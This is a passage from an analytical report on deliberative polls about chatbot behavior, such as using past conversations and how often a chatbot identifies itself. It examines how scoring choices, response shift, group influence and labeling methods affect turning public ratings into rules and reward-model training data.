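Scoring "don't know" at the midpoint of 5 keeps the same people in the average before and after deliberation, but it treats having no opinion as having a balanced one. It also creates change in the average, which rises when undecided people start to rate a popular proposal and mostly support it, even if everyone else's ratings stay the same.

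The average rating of the proposal in which users are informed hardly moved, whether "don't know" answers are left out or scored at 5. The published averages show a rise of 0.09. If they leave out "don't know" answers, scoring those answers at 5 would increase the rise to 0.18. If they already score them at 5, leaving them out would turn the rise into a fall of 0.02.

The large fall in American support for using past conversations without notice is more certain. Switching between the two rules changes the estimated fall by only about 0.05 points, because the first average was so close to 5.

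Even if everyone who stopped answering "don't know" gave a rating of 0, these newly formed opinions would explain only about a third of the fall. Without them, the second average would have been about 4.45 instead of 4.15. This assumes that nobody switched to "don't know" and that the published averages leave out "don't know" answers.

Deliberative pollsters treat "don't know" answers in different ways. *Deliberative Distortions* scores them at the midpoint when it measures opinions on whether Australia should become a republic. Fishkin and colleagues looked for majorities among party members who took a position when they decided which American proposals were highly polarized. Chang and colleagues include "don't know" answers in their percentages but do not explain how they treat them in the averages. Their tables list 393 people for every American rating, even where almost a quarter answered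 "don't know". This suggests that they scored those answers, although 393 may just be the sample size.

Knowledge questions raise a related problem. In Manchester, Luskin and colleagues scored "don't know" as wrong, which is reasonable for measuring how many people know a fact. But if 20 percent of participants switch from "don't know" to guessing at random among four answers, the share who are correct rises by about 5 points without anyone learning anything. Chang and colleagues found that knowledge gains went together with fewer "don't know" answers, and took this as a sign that people had learned new facts rather than corrected false beliefs. More guessing could explain part of this pattern.

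A survey's design affects how many people say they don't know. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, report that earlier research found that offering a "don't know" option reduces the number of usable answers without improving their quality. But they argue that including the option can have important effects on measured opinion. Without it, undecided people have to pick a number or skip the question. Even with it, some people choose the midpoint because they don't want to admit that they have no opinion. Some of the 5s in the first wave therefore probably come from people who had no opinion.

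### An average on the wrong scale

The 2023 forum asked how often a chatbot should identify itself and offered four options and "don't know". Chang and colleagues describe the averages as lying on a scale from 0 to 10, and label the question as though people had rated the statement that a chatbot should inform users they are interacting with a bot. Americans averaged 2.18 before deliberation, and 91.2 percent wanted the chatbot to tell them at least once. Read as a rating from 0 to 10, that average would wrongly suggest strong opposition to telling users.

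The published figure can be reproduced by numbering the options in order and scoring "don't know" as 5.

| US answers before deliberation | Share | Score | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time the chatbot responds | 33.6% | 1 | 0.336 |
| Periodically | 27.2% | 2 | 0.544 |
| When the user first registers | 30.4% | 3 | 0.912 |
| Unnecessary | 5.5% | 4 | 0.220 |
| Don't know | 3.3% | 5 | 0.165 |
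| Total | 100% | | 2.177 |

The total rounds to 2.18. The same method reproduces the participants' averages in all four countries and both waves, to within rounding. A higher average therefore means that participants want less frequent reminders, and a person who answers "don't know" is counted as wanting even fewer than someone who finds them unnecessary.

This error hides just over half of the change in Spain. The published average there rose by only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Without the "don't know" answers, it rose by 0.19, from 2.29 to 2.48. The share of Spanish participants who didn't know fell from 4.5 to 1.1 percent, so the later average included fewer of these scores of 5, which offset part of the real rise. In the United States, excluding the "don't know" answers increases the rise from 0.15 to 0.19.

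This question is one of only four in the United States on which the participants' change differed significantly from the controls' change. Outsiders cannot recalculate this result because the published tables do not give the controls' "don't know" answers. The controls' average fell by 0.05, which a drop of less than two percentage points in their "don't know" answers could produce.

Even a correctly scored average would be a poor summary. The share of Americans who wanted a reminder with every response fell from 33.6 to 19.1 percent, while support for periodic reminders and for a single notice at registration each rose by eight or nine points. A developer needs those percentages to choose a rule, since an average of 2.3 matches none of the options.

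The 5 has two likely origins. "Don't know" may have been the fifth answer in the data file, and someone may have forgotten to remove it. Or the analysts may have replaced every "don't know" in the survey with 5, the midpoint of the usual scale, and included this question by mistake.

If the analysts counted "don't know" as 5 throughout the survey, other results would also change when only people who gave a rating are included. The American rise for past conversations that users can delete would shrink from 0.52 to 0.35, because "don't know" answers fell from 10.6 to 2.5 percent. The Brazilian rise would shrink only from 0.32 to 0.28. Most of the difference between the two countries, which at first looked like a possible ceiling effect, would come from Americans who were undecided before deliberating.

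### When a 7 changes its meaning

All these corrections assume that a rating means the same thing in both waves, but deliberation may change its meaning, which researchers call a response shift. Before the event, a participant might give 7 to any proposal that sounds acceptable. After hearing about stronger safeguards, the same person might save ratings above 6 for proposals that include them. Their rating of the original proposal would then fall even though they find it as acceptable as before.

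The proposals about past conversations show how hard it is to tell a response shift from a change of opinion. Before deliberation, participants rated the use of past conversations almost the same whether users were only informed or could also delete their history, with a gap of between 0.07 points in Brazil and 0.25 in Germany. After deliberation, the gap ranged from 0.48 in Spain to 0.74 in Germany. Among controls, it grew only in Spain.

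Participants may have come to value the ability to delete more highly. They may also have started using the scale to compare the proposals after studying them side by side. A developer could rank the two proposals in the same order under either explanation. But the small fall in the German rating of the version without deletion, from 7.35 to 7.10, would mean less support under the first explanation and possibly no loss of support under the second.

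Subtracting the controls' change does not remove a response shift, because the event causes the shift. Ordinal models that assume fixed thresholds do not remove it either, because a moved threshold appears in their estimates as a changed opinion. Comparing two proposals helps if a participant lowers all ratings equally, since the difference between them stays the same, but not if the participant starts to use more of the scale, which makes every difference larger.

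The way ratings relate to one another may provide some evidence of whether participants are judging the same thing before and after deliberation. *A different take on the deliberative poll* observes that research on these events had concentrated on changes in the answers to individual questions and paid little attention to attitude constraint, or how closely a person's opinions on related issues fit together. If a proposal's ratings correlated with views on privacy before deliberation and with views on convenience afterward, participants would probably be judging something different, even if the average rating had stayed the same.

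Organizers could test for response shift more directly by describing a few chatbots in both surveys and asking how well each one protects its users. The descriptions would need to be clear enough that deliberation should not change how people understand them. If participants gave the same chatbot an 8 before deliberating and a 6 afterward, their standards would have changed, and analysts could account for this when comparing the other ratings.

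## What moves people between the waves

Deliberation seems to have lowered Americans' rating for using past conversations without notice by about 0.6 points, after subtracting the change in the control group. How useful that is to an AI developer depends on why the rating fell. If participants learned something about chatbots or heard a convincing argument, other Americans would probably react the same way. If they went along with their group, or deferred to a confident speaker or an expert, a forum with different groups and experts might have produced a different result.

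### Net and gross change

An average shows the net change, which can be small even when many people change their answers. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a workshop on AI regulation that vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, held in Taipei in December 2024. The 44 participants, who had chosen to attend, rated five statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), discussed them and rated them again. On the statement that AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53.1 percent changed their answer, while the average fell from −0.03 to −0.34.

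These figures are consistent with 32 people answering both times and 17 of them changing their answer. If all 17 had become less favorable, the average would have fallen by at least 0.53. It fell by only 0.31, so some people must have become more favorable. The net change was still substantial, equal to about 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The workshop had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers without the discussion, but the number could be large. In the 2023 forum, the average American rating for past conversations without notice fell by 0.97 among participants and by 0.37 among controls. If individual changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, ratings moved up or down by an average of 2.5 points among participants and 2.4 among controls. Nearly all of this individual movement would then have happened without deliberation,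 although most of the fall in the average rating would not.

The changes of rank that Goyal and colleagues found, which they call "opinion mixing", are one form of gross change. Their measure, Kendall's rank correlation (τ), compares people in pairs:

τ = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that switch

A pair of proposals switches if a person rates one higher than the other in the first wave and lower in the second. In the 2023 forum, the median τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, so about 34 percent of pairs switched among participants and 31 percent among controls. In the 2022 forum on the metaverse, the figures were 38 and 35 percent. Deliberation thus added about three switches per hundred pairs to the 31 to 35 that occurred without it.

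Goyal and colleagues see the extra switches as a sign that people reconsidered their positions. They argue that if everyone had drifted toward the average by the same proportion, nobody would have changed places. That is true only if ratings contain no chance errors. When opinions converge, the same errors are larger relative to the differences between people, so more pairs switch. But this effect is small. With a reliability of 0.5, the participants' extra convergence in 2023 would lower τ by less than 0.01, while the median difference from controls was 0.053. More careless answers are also an unlikely explanation, because they would have spread the ratings out, and the participants' ratings converged more than the controls' did. Deliberation therefore probably moved different people in different directions.

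### Learning facts

The 2023 forum asked five factual questions in both waves, and the briefing material contained all the answers. The table compares the average gain in correct answers with two measures of how far deliberation changed opinions.

| | Average gain in correct answers (percentage points) | Estimated effect on past conversations without notice | Ratings that changed differently from controls, out of 36 |
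|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.7 | −1.15 | 7 |
| Germany | 11.4 | −0.46 | 8 |
| Spain | 9.5 | −0.49 | 11 |
| US | 9.5 | −0.60 | 4 |

Ratings did not change most in the countries where participants learned most, which suggests that facts did not drive the changes. Brazilians learned least, and their share of correct answers on how chatbots work fell by 1.7 points, yet they turned most strongly against the use of past conversations without notice. Spaniards and Americans learned the same amount, but Spain had almost three times as many significant changes in ratings as the United States.

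Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and the questions were quite general. They covered uses of chatbots, their challenges, how they work, what hallucinations are and what data developers train them on. None was specifically about what a chatbot stores from old conversations, the fact most likely to affect this rating. Chang and colleagues also report knowledge results only for participants, so some of the gains may come from people who looked up an answer after the first survey.

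### Reading and discussing

Participants could have learned facts and arguments by reading the briefing at home. If reading alone changes opinions, a company could skip the discussions and send everyone a document. Two experiments have tested the effect of reading alone, but neither was about AI.

*Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects* (2010), by Cynthia Farrar, James Fishkin and colleagues, reports on a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, with 133 participants drawn from 1,032 people interviewed. The topics were the expansion of the local airport, which was already a prominent issue, and revenue sharing, which was not. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half discussed the airport first. Halfway through, everyone had received the same invitation and briefing, but only half had discussed revenue sharing. A difference between the two halves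 at that point can therefore be attributed to the discussions.

The discussions accounted for most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized experiments. The briefing, the invitation and casual talk with other participants mattered less. The effect on opinions about the airport was smaller, probably because people had already heard the arguments. The 2023 proposals about chatbots were more like revenue sharing, since few people could have thought about them for long.

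The Tanzanian experiment on gas revenue also had a group that received information without deliberating. Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017), in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, found that the information alone had no significant effect. Deliberation increased support for independent oversight of the revenue, limits on government borrowing, and selling gas abroad instead of subsidizing fuel at home. Nonparticipants in the same communities did not change their views, so participants do not seem to have passed on what they learned.

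Both experiments suggest that discussion has an effect that reading does not. This may be because people barely read a document unless they expect to discuss it. If so, discussion matters partly because it gives them a reason to pay attention. "Discussion" here also includes the sessions with experts, so neither result shows how much people learned from one another.

### What people heard in their groups

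Transcripts show more directly what people responded to. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Shaping Our Future, the 2021 event with American colleges, where 617 participants discussed voting, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups. Language models rated 6,232 statements for how far they supported the proposal (0 to 2), how well they justified the speaker's point (1 to 5) and how novel they were (1 to 5). Support is hard for people to judge too, as four graduate students all agreed on only 15 of 40 statements. The model's ratings were at least as close to their consensus as a single student's were.

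When the average support expressed in a group was one point higher, the change in the group's average rating was 1.60 points more favorable on the scale from 0 to 10. This alone does not show that the discussion changed anyone's mind, because people won over by the briefing would also have spoken in favor. The members who said nothing provide better evidence. On a typical proposal, 28 percent of a group's members made no statement, and their ratings were 1.19 points more favorable for each additional point of support from the others. The organizers formed the groups at random, so silent members had little reason to change in the same direction as their group's speakers unless they were responding to something in the discussion. Some of them may have spoken briefly, however, because the 6,232 statements exclude any shorter than 100 characters (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024, *Estimating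 Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*).

Listeners could have been responding to the arguments or just to the fact that most speakers were in favor. To separate the two, Goyal and colleagues checked whether support was more strongly linked to opinion change when speakers justified it better. With a justification score one point higher, the figure rose from 1.60 to 2.07, and with a score one point lower, it fell to 1.13. Novelty made no detectable difference. This suggests that people respond to reasons, but even poorly justified support was associated with a sizable shift.

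The evidence on justification is also weaker than it looks. Its p-value of 0.021 was calculated as if 460 combinations of group and proposal were independent, although each group supplied three or five of them. The justification score measures only whether a statement includes examples or anecdotes, so a vivid story about a chatbot that revealed someone's secrets would score highly even if such cases were extremely rare. A developer would want to know whether a common risk or a memorable exception persuaded participants, but the score can't distinguish the two.

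### Conformity and confident speakers

*Deliberative Distortions* looks for signs of group pressure in 21 deliberative polls held between 1994 and 2009, covering 372 small groups and 2,601 group-issue pairs. If people mainly seek approval and avoid disagreement, the opinions within a group should become more alike. The group's average should also move toward the end of the scale it was already nearer, because most of what members hear supports the side the group started on. If socially advantaged members dominate, the average should move toward the initial opinions of men and of people with more education or income. If people instead weigh the arguments, there is no reason to expect any of these patterns consistently.

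| Sign of group pressure | How often it occurred | Average change, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Members became more alike | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 0.13 |
| Average moved toward the nearer end of the scale | 45.4% | 0.22 points away from that end |
| Average moved toward the advantaged members' initial opinion | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the type of advantage | Between 0.15 points away and 0.08 points toward |

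Only the first pattern occurred more than half the time, and its average size was tiny. Some of it would probably have happened without discussion. Among controls in the 2023 forum, answering a second time reduced the standard deviation of ratings by about 3 percent. In a group with a standard deviation of 2.45, that would be a fall of 0.07, about half the average in the table.

These results count against strong group pressure but not against every kind of influence by confident speakers. Confident people are not always men, well educated or rich. If their opinions vary, some groups will follow them up the scale and others down, and the averages in the last two rows will stay near zero. But if groups had simply copied one member, opinions within each group would also have become much more alike, and they didn't. Participants may still have given extra weight to whoever spoke best.

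Two other experiments suggest the same. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) applied a statistical model of persuasion in small groups to a large randomized experiment and found persuasion instead of a move to the extremes. *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2022), which reports an experiment in Tanzania, found no evidence that the effects came from facilitators or other group members. This result is hard to reconcile with Goyal and colleagues' finding that silent participants moved with their group. Goyal and colleagues' American study measured what people said, which may influence participants more than who is in the room, but the two events also differed in country, topic and format.

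How an event is run probably affects how much people conform. Participants in deliberative polls give their final ratings in private. At the vTaiwan workshop, a screen showed the votes as they came in, and the standard deviation of answers about disclosing algorithms fell by a quarter. Yang and Bachmann warn that a live display can push people toward the prevailing opinion, and suggest holding some votes in secret.

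In Meta's forums, the speaking queue and time limits made it harder for one person to take over the discussion. Gelauff and colleagues found that the software's prompts made silent participants 65 percent more likely to ask to speak within the next 30 seconds. Their prompted statements were rated about as highly as unprompted ones.

### Experts and the sponsor

Much less is known about the influence of experts. Participants in the 2023 forum answered the second survey after the last expert session, so the ratings combine the effects of the experts and the group discussions. The Tanzanian result on facilitators doesn't settle the question, because facilitators run the discussion, while experts are there to teach participants. Participants may have good reason to trust an expert on a technical point, such as whether a company can fully delete a conversation, but it would be more worrying if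 they adopted the expert's view on whether companies should be allowed to keep it.

Organizers could measure the effect of the expert session by adding a short survey just before it. They could also randomly assign groups to hear different expert panels. If the ratings depended heavily on which panel people heard, a developer using those ratings would be following the organizers' choice of experts as much as the public's views.

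Meta's sponsorship may also have influenced participants, although their turn against the use of past conversations suggests that the forum did not simply promote Meta's products. Their general opinions of chatbots became more favorable in some respects and less favorable in others. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose in all four countries, by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States. Agreement that chatbots will make students lose the ability to think critically fell in all four, by between 0.7 points in the United States and 7.1 in Brazil. The sponsorship could still have had a subtler influence, for instance through the choice of topics. Running the same forum under a different sponsor would be a better test.

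### How long the changes last

The best evidence on whether changed opinions last comes from America in One Room, the 2019 poll of American voters. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of the poll's 523 participants and 844 controls ten months after the event. It combines each person's answers on the 26 highly polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows the participants' average scores.

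| Issue | Before | Right after | Ten months later | Share of the change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| All issues | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

Two thirds of the overall change had disappeared, and the largest changes had mostly faded. Compared with the controls, the participants showed no clear lasting effect. Regression to the mean cannot explain this reversal in the whole sample's average.

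Fishkin and colleagues argue that this reversion does not undermine a deliberative poll as a form of public consultation. The poll is meant to find out what people think just after they have weighed the competing arguments, while the issues are fresh. Afterward they forget some of those arguments and return to their usual media and friends, in this case during a bitter election campaign. But opinions would also revert if participants had been going along with the people in the room and stopped once they got home. The ratings would look the same in both cases, but asking participants which arguments they still remembered, and whether they still found them convincing, would help to tell the two apart.

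The event seems to have had a more lasting effect on voting than on views about particular policies. A year later, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points among controls. Participants were slightly more liberal and better educated from the start, which could account for part of the gap. But Fishkin and colleagues predicted each participant's vote from their initial opinions and background, and participants with moderately liberal scores were more likely to choose Biden than predicted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement, since participants followed the campaign more closely and were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing.

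It is not known whether opinions about chatbots would last any longer. Chang and colleagues describe only two surveys for the 2023 forum, and the published results of the later AI polls also appear to stop at the second wave. Chatbots were not the subject of an election campaign, so participants may have faced less pressure to return to their old views. But many of them will have used chatbots since, and a year of convenient recommendations from a chatbot that remembers them could change their minds about chatbots remembering past conversations. A third wave would also need to include the control group, because American opinion of AI changed so much between 2023 and 2025 that the participants' later ratings would be hard to interpret on their own.

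## Turning each wave into rules and preference pairs

A developer can turn the ratings from a deliberative poll into rules for a behavior specification or into preference pairs for a reward model. In both cases, the developer has to make decisions that the participants never made, and some of those decisions affect the result more than the choice of wave does.

### Turning ratings into rules

To turn a proposal into a rule, a developer chooses how much support it needs, words the rule, and records how many people disagreed. The table applies three possible thresholds to the American answers to the 36 questions with a scale from 0 to 10. The first row covers only the 26 of these for which Chang and colleagues also report the percentage opposed. Two questions asked people to choose between opposite positions, and for these "in favor" means the position at 10.

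| Support required | Passed before deliberation | Passed after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| More people in favor than opposed | 23 of 26 | 21 of 26 |
| More than half of all participants in favor | 19 of 36 | 25 of 36 |
| At least two thirds of all participants in favor | 5 of 36 | 8 of 36 |

The choice of threshold affects the number of rules more than the choice of wave. Requiring two thirds in favor instead of a simple majority removes 17 of the 25 rules that the second wave would support, while using the first wave instead of the second removes six. Some of those six depend on how the developer counts "don't know" answers. Chang and colleagues report these answers for four of the six questions, and excluding them leaves a majority in favor before deliberation on three of the four.

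A developer that sets a threshold also needs a default for cases where neither side reaches it. In the first wave, neither side had a majority of Americans on the use of past conversations without notice, so a developer that requires a majority would have no rule to adopt. In the second wave, a narrow majority was opposed, which would produce a ban. If the developer requires two thirds, neither wave produces a rule, and the chatbot keeps the behavior the developer had already chosen.

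The next step is to word the rule. Rejecting the use of past conversations without notice could mean that a chatbot should never use them, or that it should tell the user first. Responses to the other proposals on the subject support the second reading, since most Americans favored using past conversations if the user is informed. A developer could write: "Use earlier conversations only if the user knows that you do." But participants did not say whether a line in the terms of service is enough notice, or whether the chatbot has to mention it each time. They also did not consider exceptions, such as a user who described a medical emergency the day before.

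Recording the dissent alongside each rule in the behavior specification helps with later decisions. After deliberation, 14.3 percent of American participants opposed the use of past conversations even when the user is informed, which is a reason to let people turn the feature off. About a third favored it even without notice, and some of them might find repeated notices annoying. Without this record, the staff who later revise the rule cannot tell whether 52 percent or 95 percent supported it.

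### Proposals that switch sides

Among the 26 American questions in the first row of the table, two went from net support to net opposition. One was about the use of past conversations without notice. Support initially led by 8.0 points, but this result was unclear because the margin of error is about 9 points for a sample of this size. After deliberation, opposition led by 17.8 points, well beyond that margin.

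The result holds when the developer counts only the part of the change that the control group did not share. Subtracting the adjusted fall of 0.60 from the first average of 5.11 gives 4.52, which is below the midpoint of 5. If individual ratings and changes have a standard deviation of 3, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4.0 to almost exactly 5.0, so the adjusted evidence against the practice is fairly good but not overwhelming. The developer cannot adjust the percentages in the same way because Chang and colleagues publish only averages for the control group.

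The other proposal to switch sides was that a chatbot designed as an assistant should be able to give responses that some people might find offensive. Support fell from 42.3 to 38.3 percent and opposition rose from 40.1 to 42.6 percent. The average fell from 4.92 to 4.78, below 5 both times. The controls' average fell more, from 5.34 to 4.77, so the adjusted change is a rise of 0.44, which would put the average at 5.36.

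The first-wave percentages and the adjusted average would thus support a rule allowing such responses, while the second-wave percentages and both published averages would support a rule forbidding them. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. The sensible reading is that Americans were evenly divided in both waves, so a rule either way would reflect the developer's own judgment rather than the poll.

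### How often a chatbot should identify itself

The question of how often a chatbot should tell users it is a chatbot is easier to turn into a rule, because its answers already describe what the chatbot would do.

| US answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Every time the chatbot responds | 33.6% | 19.1% |
| Periodically, for example every few questions | 27.2% | 36.6% |
| When the user first registers | 30.4% | 38.7% |
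| Unnecessary | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Don't know | 3.3% | 2.3% |

A developer that adopts the most popular answer from the first wave would have the chatbot identify itself in every response, while one that uses the second wave would have it do so only at registration. Both leads are small, at 3.2 and 2.1 points, and chance could explain either. The fall in support for having the chatbot identify itself in every response is much more certain.

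The early lead for constant notices may also reflect who took part. Before deliberation, participants wanted more frequent notices than controls did, and this was the only American question on which the two groups differed significantly.

Choosing the median answer gives a different result. With the answers ordered from most to least frequent notice and "don't know" left out, the median was "periodically" in both waves. The median suits this question because the answers have a natural order. Someone who wants a notice with every response would presumably prefer periodic notices to a single one at registration. If everyone prefers answers closer to their own, periodic notices would beat every other option in a two-way vote, both before and after deliberation. After deliberation, they would beat notices with every response by 80 to 20 percent and a single notice at registration by 57 to 43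 percent.

The most popular answer in the second wave was notice at registration, but 55.7 percent of participants in that wave wanted notices more often, down from 60.8 percent in the first. A rule based on the median answer would satisfy more participants, though the developer would still have to decide what "periodically" means. The survey's example, "every few questions", could mean every third response or every tenth.

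### Turning ratings into preference pairs

To make training data from the ratings, a developer writes scenarios in which a proposal matters, generates pairs of responses in which one follows the proposal and the other breaks it, and uses the ratings to mark the better response in each pair.

The earlier example of a user with a nut allergy shows how a preference label can be wrong. If answer A leaves out nuts without mentioning last month's conversation, it follows the proposal to use past conversations without notice. Answer B includes walnuts and does not follow the proposal. A developer who labels this pair using the second-wave ratings would mark answer B as better, although no participant was asked about serving nuts to someone with an allergy.

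Suppose answer C also leaves out the nuts, but tells the user that the chatbot remembers the allergy and how to delete that memory. Comparing A with C isolates the question of notice. The label for this pair should come from the ratings of the two proposals rather than the share of people who favored use without notice, because someone can accept use without notice and still prefer to be told. Americans rated use with notice and deletion 1.87 points higher than use without notice before deliberation, and 3.35 points higher after it. Answer C is therefore preferred in both waves, and the apparent reversal disappears.

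The reversal matters when the alternative response ignores the earlier conversation. Suppose a user who once mentioned disliking horror films asks for something to watch. One response leaves out horror without saying so, and the other offers a general list. First-wave ratings slightly favor the list without horror, while second-wave ratings favor the general list.

Developers also decide how many scenarios to write and what they are about. A participant may have been thinking of films or medical advice when rating the proposal, but the same rating would label pairs about both. If half the scenarios concern health, the reward model will mostly learn what the rating implies for health. A proposal with 1,000 pairs will also influence training more than one with 100, even if the public rated them equally important.

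### Training on a divided public

In the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, the gap between two responses' scores, s_A − s_B, determines the probability P that a person prefers response A to response B. If a share p of people prefer A, training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = −p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

The loss is smallest when P equals p, which requires a score gap of

s_A − s_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

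A soft label keeps the share p. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives the example of a 70 percent chance that one response is better, and notes that a threshold turns such a label into a binary one. This hard label sets p to 1 for the majority's choice. Reward modeling usually uses majority labels, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024).

The table shows both kinds of label for pairs in which one response follows an American proposal and the other breaks it. The percentages include only people who took a side.

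| The response follows the proposal that... | Soft label, before → after | Score gap, before → after | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| chatbots use past conversations without notice | 55% → 40% | +0.20 → −0.42 | Reverses |
| chatbots use past conversations if the user is informed | 84% → 84% | +1.64 → +1.65 | Same |
| chatbots use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 85% → 90% | +1.72 → +2.15 | Same |
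| entertaining chatbots stay in their role | 66% → 75% | +0.65 → +1.09 | Same |
| assistants may give offensive responses | 51% → 47% | +0.05 → −0.11 | Reverses |

Hard labels exaggerate some differences between the waves and erase others. A four-point change on offensive responses reverses the label, while a nine-point change on entertaining chatbots leaves it the same. Hard labels also give a 51 percent majority the same weight as a 90 percent majority. With p set to 1, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so the final gap depends on when training stops, not on the size of the majority.

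Soft labels keep small differences small in the reward model, but later training can enlarge them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual next step, in which a setting called β controls how strongly the language model follows the reward model's scores. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to use past conversations silently or to ignore them. With β at 1, it would use them 55 percent of the time after training on the first wave and 40 percent after training on the second. With β at 10, the figures would be 88 and 1.5 percent. A developer who preserved the split of opinion in the labels could still produce a chatbot that behaves as though the public were nearly unanimous.

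Soft labels also cannot distinguish a divided public from an indifferent one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only as a smaller score gap. A gap near zero could mean that half the public strongly wants a behavior and half strongly rejects it, or that nobody cares. The paper proposes collecting judgments of single responses as well as pairs, such as whether each response is good, normal or bad. The two cutoffs between these ratings are enough to estimate both the average opinion and its spread, assuming that opinions follow a normal distribution.

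Poll ratings already have this form, since Chang and colleagues sort them into opposed, in the middle and in favor. If "in the middle" covers opinions from 4.5 to 5.5, the American answers on past conversations without notice imply an average of 5.4 before deliberation and 4.1 after it, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 3.6. The published average before deliberation is 5.11, so the method is only approximate. But the wide spread in both waves indicates a divided public, which a developer might serve better with a setting than with a single rule.

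### When the label changes the winner

The choice between hard and soft labels can also change which response wins when there are more than two responses. According to *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Bradley–Terry training on preferences from people who disagree ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each alternative. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people ranking colors. Three put blue first, red second and green last, while two put red first, green second and blue last. Red wins seven comparisons and blue wins six, so training favors red even though most people rank blue first. Halpern and colleagues add that majority labels lead to a different ranking, based on how many two-way votes each response wins.

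The two kinds of label can disagree on the question of how often a chatbot should identify itself, which has four options. The outcome depends on people's second choices, which the survey did not ask for. Suppose that everyone who chose periodic notices would prefer a notice at registration to one with every response, and that half of those who chose registration would prefer no notice to periodic ones.

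| Method | Winner before deliberation | Winner after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer | Every response | Registration |
| Median answer | Periodically | Periodically |
| Pairs with hard labels | Periodically | Periodically |
| Pairs with soft labels | Periodically | Registration |

With soft labels, registration would win the second wave because people would prefer it to the average alternative 73 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for periodic notices. Periodic notices could win instead if people's second choices were different. The developer would have to guess those choices or run another survey.

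### Comparing two popular proposals

Developers often need to know which of two popular proposals matters more. For example, after deliberation, 75.8 percent of American participants said that chatbots meant for information should be consistent and predictable, and 75.2 percent said that users should be able to control how predictable a chatbot is. These proposals conflict when a user asks such a chatbot for unpredictable answers. Their average ratings were 7.67 and 7.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

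Even a larger gap between averages does not show what most people prefer. After deliberation, Americans rated using past conversations 0.54 points higher when users are informed and can delete them than when users are only informed. That gap could arise if everyone preferred the version with deletion by about half a point, or if 70 percent preferred the version without deletion by one point and the other 30 percent preferred the version with deletion by 4.1 points. The majority label would be the version with deletion in the first case and the version without it in the second. The percentages in favor don't settle which case is true. One version was favored by 74.5 percent and the other by 78.0 percent, so at least 52.5 percent favored both, and the published figures do not show which version those people liked more.

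A rating scale's ceiling shrinks the measured gap between two popular proposals, just as it shrinks a change between waves, and this affects the labels. Suppose everyone's true opinion of proposal A is exactly one point higher than their opinion of proposal B, with averages of 9 and 8 and a standard deviation of 3 for each. About a quarter of people have an opinion of B above 10, the top of the scale, so they rate both proposals 10. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, the soft label for A falls from 100 percent to about 87 percent. The hard label still correctly favors A, but when real differences are small and ties are common, a few careless answers can decide the majority.

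With individual answers, a developer could compare each person's two ratings directly. Goyal and colleagues used such data for the 2023 forum, and the data from America in One Room are publicly available, according to *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026). Individual answers would also contain more information than ordinary preference pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that identifying the different types of people behind a set of preferences requires rankings of at least three responses. Each participant in the 2023 forum rated dozens of proposals, which amounts to a long ranking.

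Chance errors would still make individual comparisons unreliable. Suppose everyone prefers deletion by 0.54 points, and ratings have a standard deviation of 3 and a reliability of 0.5. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, about 43 percent of people would appear to prefer the version without deletion. The resulting soft label of 57 percent would look like deep disagreement, even though everyone prefers deletion.

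Such errors also affect ordinary training data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether answers reflect real preferences before combining them. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. An organizer could make a similar check by asking participants to rate some proposals twice in the same wave.

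### What developers have done with public input

No developer appears to have published a model trained on deliberative-poll ratings. *DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closest, using the results of four American polls as a benchmark for how chatbots influence people's views. Several projects have used other kinds of public input to train models or write rules, and they had to make the same decisions about thresholds and wording.

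The best-known early example is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project of the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. A sample of 1,002 American adults voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added their own. They had no briefing or group discussions, so their votes resemble the first wave of a deliberative poll more than the second.

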